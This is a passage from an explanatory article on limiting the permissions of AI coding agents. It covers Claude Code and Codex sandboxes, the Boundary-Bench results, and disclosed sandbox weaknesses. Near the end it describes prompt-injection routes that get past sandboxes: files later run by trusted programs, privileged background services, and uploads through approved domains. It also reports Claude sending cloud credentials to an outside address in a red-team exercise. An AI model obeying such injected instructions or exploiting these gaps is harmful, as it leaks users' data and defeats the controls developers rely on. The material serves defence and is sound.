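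| Publish a release | Read and edit `package.json`; run `npm test`, `git push` and `npm publish` |

A file that covers all three tasks needs ten permissions. That is five more than the rounding error requires, seven more than the documentation and five more than the release. A file limited to the permissions common to all three would be empty. A new task can add permissions to the full list but not remove any, so a fixed file that allows everything the agent needs will grant more excess permissions as the agent takes on a wider range of tasks.

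*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives a larger example. A coding agent connects to GitHub with a common type of access token that covers all the user's repositories. It can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. A narrower token would suit that task but stop the agent from repairing a failing build in its next task.

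*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends setting permissions afresh for each task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test doesn't also get write access to the system that builds and releases the software. The best evidence for and against this approach comes from the Ajar tests, in which Progent and AC4A both had a model write rules for each task. Both left little unnecessary access open, but AC4A reduced the number of completed tasks and Progent did not, so setting permissions for each task doesn't guarantee a usable system.

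An agent could also acquire permissions one step at a time. Xu simulated 23,448 sequences of operations on Google's services and always took the narrowest permission available for the next step. In at least 98.8% of the sequences, the permissions acquired this way were also minimal for the whole job. Google's permissions are unusually fine-grained, so this may not hold for a service with broader ones.

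PAuth goes further and treats the user's request itself as the authorisation. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) tests PAuth on 100 user tasks and 634 calls that deviate from them, using a benchmark also called AuthBench but unrelated to the one for coding agents. The request has to be specific. For example, a request to pay the amount on a bill doesn't contain the amount, so the agent should look it up before submitting the task. Otherwise, PAuth has to ask the user during the work.

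Coding requests are usually much vaguer than payment requests. "Fix the failing tests" names no files, and neither the developer nor the agent knows which ones need changing until the agent has investigated. So anyone writing a policy at the start has to guess what the task will need or allow permissions to be added later. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* also points out that nobody has shown how well runtime policy checks work in software repositories, where ordinary documentation is full of real commands.

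Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set. Each loan uses up part of a budget. It uses more of the budget if the permission is more powerful or if the session is closer to combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. The system refuses any permission that would complete this combination, even if the agent has already given back the other two. Allow and deny rules can't express that kind of limit. The proposal is still a design, and the researchers leave open how well it would work.

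With current tools, developers can bring permissions closer to what a task needs by separating rules according to how long they should last. The project's shared file can hold the limits that apply to every task, such as a deny rule for the password file, and a few permissions that nearly every task uses. Access for one job can go in the options that start the session, such as Claude Code's `--settings`, so that it lasts only for that session. In the example, `npm publish` would be available only on release day.

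## What does a sandbox add, and what do tight limits cost?

Even a session whose permissions cover only one task can run a script that does more than its command shows. Permission rules don't check what the script does once it is running, but a sandbox still limits which files and network addresses the script and anything it starts can reach. These limits also hold if the harness misreads the command, as long as the command runs inside the sandbox.

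### What Claude Code's sandbox covers

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. A developer can turn it on with the `/sandbox` command or in a settings file. It works on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (Linux running inside Windows), but when Claude Code runs directly on Windows, it runs commands without the sandbox. The table shows what a sandboxed command can reach by default, according to Anthropic.

| Resource | Default access |
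|---|---|
| Reading files | The whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, apart from paths somebody has denied |
| Writing files | The working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the developer has added |
| Configuration inside those folders, such as `.mcp.json`, `.vscode` and git hooks | Reading only |
| Network | No hosts until somebody approves one |

If the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux machine lacks a required package, Claude Code runs commands without it. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code exit instead.

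The sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for files and web pages follow the permission rules, while hooks and local MCP servers run with the developer's full access. Turning on the sandbox therefore doesn't protect a developer from a stranger's MCP server installed locally. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended work. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine also isolates the other tools and servers.

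Because sandboxed commands can read almost everything, developers have to list the credentials they want to protect. They can block a file or remove an environment variable. They can also mask a credential, so that a command gets only a placeholder. A proxy outside the sandbox then inserts the real value into requests to chosen hosts. This lets a script use an access token at GitHub, where it can do anything the token permits, but the script cannot print the token or send it elsewhere. On macOS, masking a file blocks it.

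### How permission rules become sandbox limits

Claude Code builds the sandbox's limits from the sandbox settings and the permission rules together.

| Permission rule | Effect on sandboxed commands |
|---|---|
| Allow rule for `Edit` with a path | They can write there, except to protected configuration |
| Deny rule for `Edit` with a path | They can't write there |
| Deny rule for `Read` with a path | They can't read there |
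| Allow rule for `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` | They can connect to that host |
| Allow rule for `WebFetch` alone | None |

The merging works in only one direction, so sandbox settings don't restrict the built-in tools. If a developer blocks a folder with the sandbox's `denyRead` setting, shell commands can't read it but the `Read` tool still can, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit `WebFetch`. It is usually safer to write a restriction as a permission rule, which applies to both the built-in tools and sandboxed commands.

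Sandbox settings and permission rules also use different syntax. A path such as `/tmp/build` starts at the root of the file system in a sandbox setting, but not in a permission rule. A domain rule ending in an asterisk, such as `example.*`, works for `WebFetch` but has no effect on the sandbox.

Merging can also widen access. When a sandboxed command tries to reach a new host, Claude Code may prompt the developer for approval. If the developer chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the answer as a `WebFetch` allow rule, so an approval meant for a package manager also lets the agent fetch pages from that host.

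### Which prompts the sandbox replaces

By default, Claude Code runs sandboxed commands without asking, even in Manual mode. Anthropic treats the sandbox as a substitute for a general ask rule on the shell, so `Bash` in the ask list does not trigger a prompt for sandboxed commands. A more specific ask rule, such as `Bash(git push *)`, still triggers one. Deny rules still block the commands they match, and deletions of critical directories still go through the usual checks. Developers can restore the skipped prompts by selecting the sandbox's regular permissions mode.

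In Manual mode, the developer sees a prompt when the agent changes a source file with its editing tool, but not when it makes the same change with a sandboxed shell command. Someone who relies on edit prompts to review code should review the finished diff instead.

When the sandbox blocks something a command needs, the agent can ask to run the command again outside the sandbox. In Manual mode the developer decides, and in `auto` mode a reviewer model does. But an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. The rule `Bash(npm run *)` from the earlier example would therefore let a project script run outside the sandbox in Manual mode without a prompt. Developers who turn on the sandbox can guard against this by reviewing their old allow rules, or by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`, which turns off the retry.

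Some programs, including Docker, don't work in the sandbox, and many database clients can't connect even to an approved host. Developers can exclude such commands from the sandbox, but those commands then run with full access. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, according to the company's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 20, 2025). Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) and InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (July 2026) give the same figure. Both seem to restate the 2025 result, since neither describes a new measurement.

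An 84% reduction means a developer who would have seen 100 prompts sees 16. That should help with approval fatigue, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stops. The reduction may also be smaller now, because most interactive sessions start with a reviewer model that already replaces many prompts.

### The sandbox in Codex

Codex's sandbox is on by default and has a version for native Windows. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the limits apply to the agent's built-in file operations as well as to commands such as git and test runners.

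OpenAI's Codex now has three built-in permission profiles. `:read-only` stops local commands from changing files, `:workspace` lets them write in the project and the system's temporary directories, and `:danger-full-access` removes the limits. Under default settings, the operating system gives Codex users more protection than Claude Code users.

### What Boundary-Bench measured

Tighter limits can make an agent fail at its task or spend more on it. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, August 2026) measured both effects with Boundary-Bench, which adds security restrictions to an existing test of command-line work. The researchers work at Accomplish AI, which funded the study.

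The study covered 12 model-harness pairs on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code, Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build, and four other models in a harness called Terminus-2. Each pair tried each task three times at each of three policy levels, for 9,612 scored runs.

| Policy level | What the agent could do |
|---|---|
| Control | Act as root (the administrator account), write anywhere and use the whole internet |
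| Non-root | Act only as an ordinary user, with the network and file system otherwise open |
| NIST-derived high | Act as an ordinary user with no way to gain privileges, write in a few folders and reach 205 approved domains |

The strictest level takes its name from a catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency. The researchers adapted the level's list of domains from the defaults for the web version of Claude Code and didn't add sites that particular tasks needed. They also didn't tell the agents about the restrictions, so an agent discovered a limit only when a command failed.

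Under the strictest policy, every pair completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. The table shows the extremes, along with GPT-5.6 Luna, whose costs rose least.

| Model and harness | Change in success rate, in percentage points | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 with Grok Build | −7.1 | +167.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code | −18.3 | +21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex | −18.0 | +16.0% |

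Grok 4.5 kept most of its success, but at a much higher cost. Its success rate fell from 82.0% to 74.9%, while the cost of one pass through all 89 tasks rose from $46.20 to $123.49. Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% to 53.9%, but its cost rose only from $13.28 to $15.41. A company that chose a model from its unrestricted results could therefore face higher costs or more failures than it expected.

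Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest policy because they required something it forbade. The researchers showed that the other 82 had a permitted solution. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 of them, and the researchers wrote new solutions for the other 32. Excluding the impossible tasks, the losses ranged from 2.4 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5.

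Most of the average loss on those 82 tasks came from taking away root access. Success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% at the non-root level, then to 65.1% at the strictest. An agent on a developer's own computer normally runs as an ordinary user already, so its starting point resembles the non-root level. From there, the further restrictions lowered success by only 1.8 points on average. The extra expense could still be considerable. For Grok 4.5, moving from the non-root level to the strictest raised the cost of all 89 tasks from $81.59 to $123.49.

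### How the restricted agents failed

Davidovich and colleagues sorted failed runs by how long they lasted. They classed failures that used at least 95% of the allowed time as timeouts, and those among the shortest tenth of runs for their task as early stops. They counted the rest as wrong solutions, except for a few technical errors that the table leaves out.

| Policy level (82 solvable tasks) | Success | Wrong solution | Timeout | Early stop |
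|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 72.5% | 12.8% | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 15.5% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 15.5% | 16.4% | 2.7% |

About 59% of the restricted agents' additional failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. The agents rarely gave up sooner. The models in Terminus-2 accounted for most of the extra timeouts, while the additional failures in Codex were almost always wrong answers submitted in time. A wrong answer may be more troublesome for a developer than a timeout, because the developer has to notice it.

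To see what the agents were doing, the researchers ran Luna on two tasks, 100 times each with no restrictions and 100 times each under the strictest policy, then read all 200 restricted runs. Under the strictest policy, the success rate stayed at about 84% for building the CompCert compiler but fell from 90% to 29% for a task that used the machine-learning library Caffe. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. In nearly every case, the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding substitute data when the usual download failed.

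Agents could also keep trying to connect even though a network limit was permanent. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 blocked attempts, compared with 1.4 for runs that lacked a privilege. Claude Code gives the agent the name of the host its sandbox blocked, which might prevent some of these attempts, but Boundary-Bench didn't test that.

The failures were fairly predictable from whether a task's original solution still worked in the sandbox. On the 50 tasks where it did, success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be due to chance. On the 32 that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A development team could make a similar check by running its normal build and tests in the sandbox before giving the project to an agent. If they fail, the team can grant access to the missing folder or host instead of leaving the agent to look for a workaround.

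Some apparent failures came from faulty tests. In one task, agents installed a working tool in a folder they were allowed to use, but the benchmark checked for it elsewhere. After the researchers corrected the check, the success rate on that task under the strictest policy rose from zero to 80.6%. The results for the individual pairs still use the original checks, so they slightly overstate the losses.

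### What three trials can support

With only three trials per task, a drop from three passes to two may be chance. Averaging over 89 tasks makes the overall rates steadier, but Davidovich and colleagues gave no margins of error for the individual pairs and don't present them as a ranking. The difference between Claude Sonnet 5's loss of 18.3 points and Luna's 18.0 is too small to mean anything. Grok 4.5's much smaller loss is probably real, but the study can't show whether it is due to the model or its harness.

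The harness can greatly affect success rates. Without restrictions, Luna succeeded 71.9% of the time in Codex but 34.5% in Grok Build. All the main results also come from one benchmark and one setting for reasoning effort.

Boundary-Bench found that restrictions lowered performance on solvable tasks by an average of 7.4 points, but it did not test how many attacks they prevented. That loss may be acceptable to a company that handles medical records, but may not be to someone experimenting in an empty virtual machine.

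### When the agent's output leaves the sandbox

A sandbox can enforce its limits correctly and still not protect the developer from what the agent wrote. In July 2026, the security company Pillar disclosed seven weaknesses in the sandboxes of the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, the attacks began with prompt injection, for example in a project's documentation or a bug report.

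The main problem arose when the agent, without leaving its sandbox, wrote a file it was allowed to write. A trusted program outside the sandbox, such as an editor extension, later read the file and acted on it with the developer's full access.

Pillar also found that some sandboxes relied on lists of forbidden actions that didn't keep up with the operating system. Others let the agent contact a powerful background service that ran outside the sandbox and could act on the agent's behalf. The Codex command-list flaw described earlier was one of the seven flaws Pillar found.

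| Product | Weakness | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Project configuration could run commands outside the sandbox | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | The agent could act through a privileged background service | The vendors fixed it |
| Codex | The harness trusted a command by name | OpenAI fixed it and paid a reward |
| Antigravity | Two ways round the sandbox | Google was less concerned than the other vendors |

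The disagreement over Antigravity was about how serious the findings were. The Next Web describes Google as dismissing them, and Pillar itself considered both difficult to exploit. That difficulty is a reason to fix more urgent flaws first, but a weaker reason to leave these unfixed, because a developer who turns on a sandbox expects it to contain the agent even when the agent is following an attacker's instructions.

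Claude Code tries to prevent this kind of problem by blocking sandboxed commands from writing to many files that other programs run automatically. Anthropic lists shell startup files, editor settings and git hooks among them, and a developer can't exempt one of these paths without turning off all of the sandbox's file limits. But a list like this can't include the source code, tests and build scripts that the agent needs to change. If the developer later runs those tests in an ordinary terminal, the new code has the developer's full access. Reviewing the changes first or running the tests in a container reduces the risk.

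### What a sandbox can't judge

A sandbox can check whether a command may connect to a host, but not whether the connection serves the user's purpose. If its rules allow a code-hosting site, it can't distinguish saving work to the team's repository from sending the same files to a stranger's. By default, Claude Code's network proxy checks only the name of the requested host and doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted connections. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak.

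Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine. It had to be able to reach Anthropic's own service, so that domain was on the approved list. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on the service, and the list did not block the upload. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means approving everything a program can do there.

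Anthropic fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carried the access token issued to that virtual machine. The attacker had supplied a different credential, so checking whose authority the request used was enough to stop it. This resembles Hardy's solution to the confused deputy and doesn't require judging what the user wanted. But it works only because Anthropic controls the service and the token, and a developer who allows someone else's website usually doesn't have that control.

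A reviewer model can consider the purpose of a request, but it can be fooled when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A sandbox that blocked that address, or kept the credentials out of reach, would have stopped the leak regardless of who gave the instruction.

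Claude Code can now combine the two checks. In `auto` mode with the sandbox on, the agent lists any additional hosts a command needs, and the reviewer model evaluates them together with the command. If it approves, the sandbox opens those hosts for that command alone, so downloading a package doesn't leave the package site open for the rest of the session. This is closer to least privilege than a standing list of allowed domains, although the reviewer still has to detect when a command sends data it shouldn't to a familiar site.
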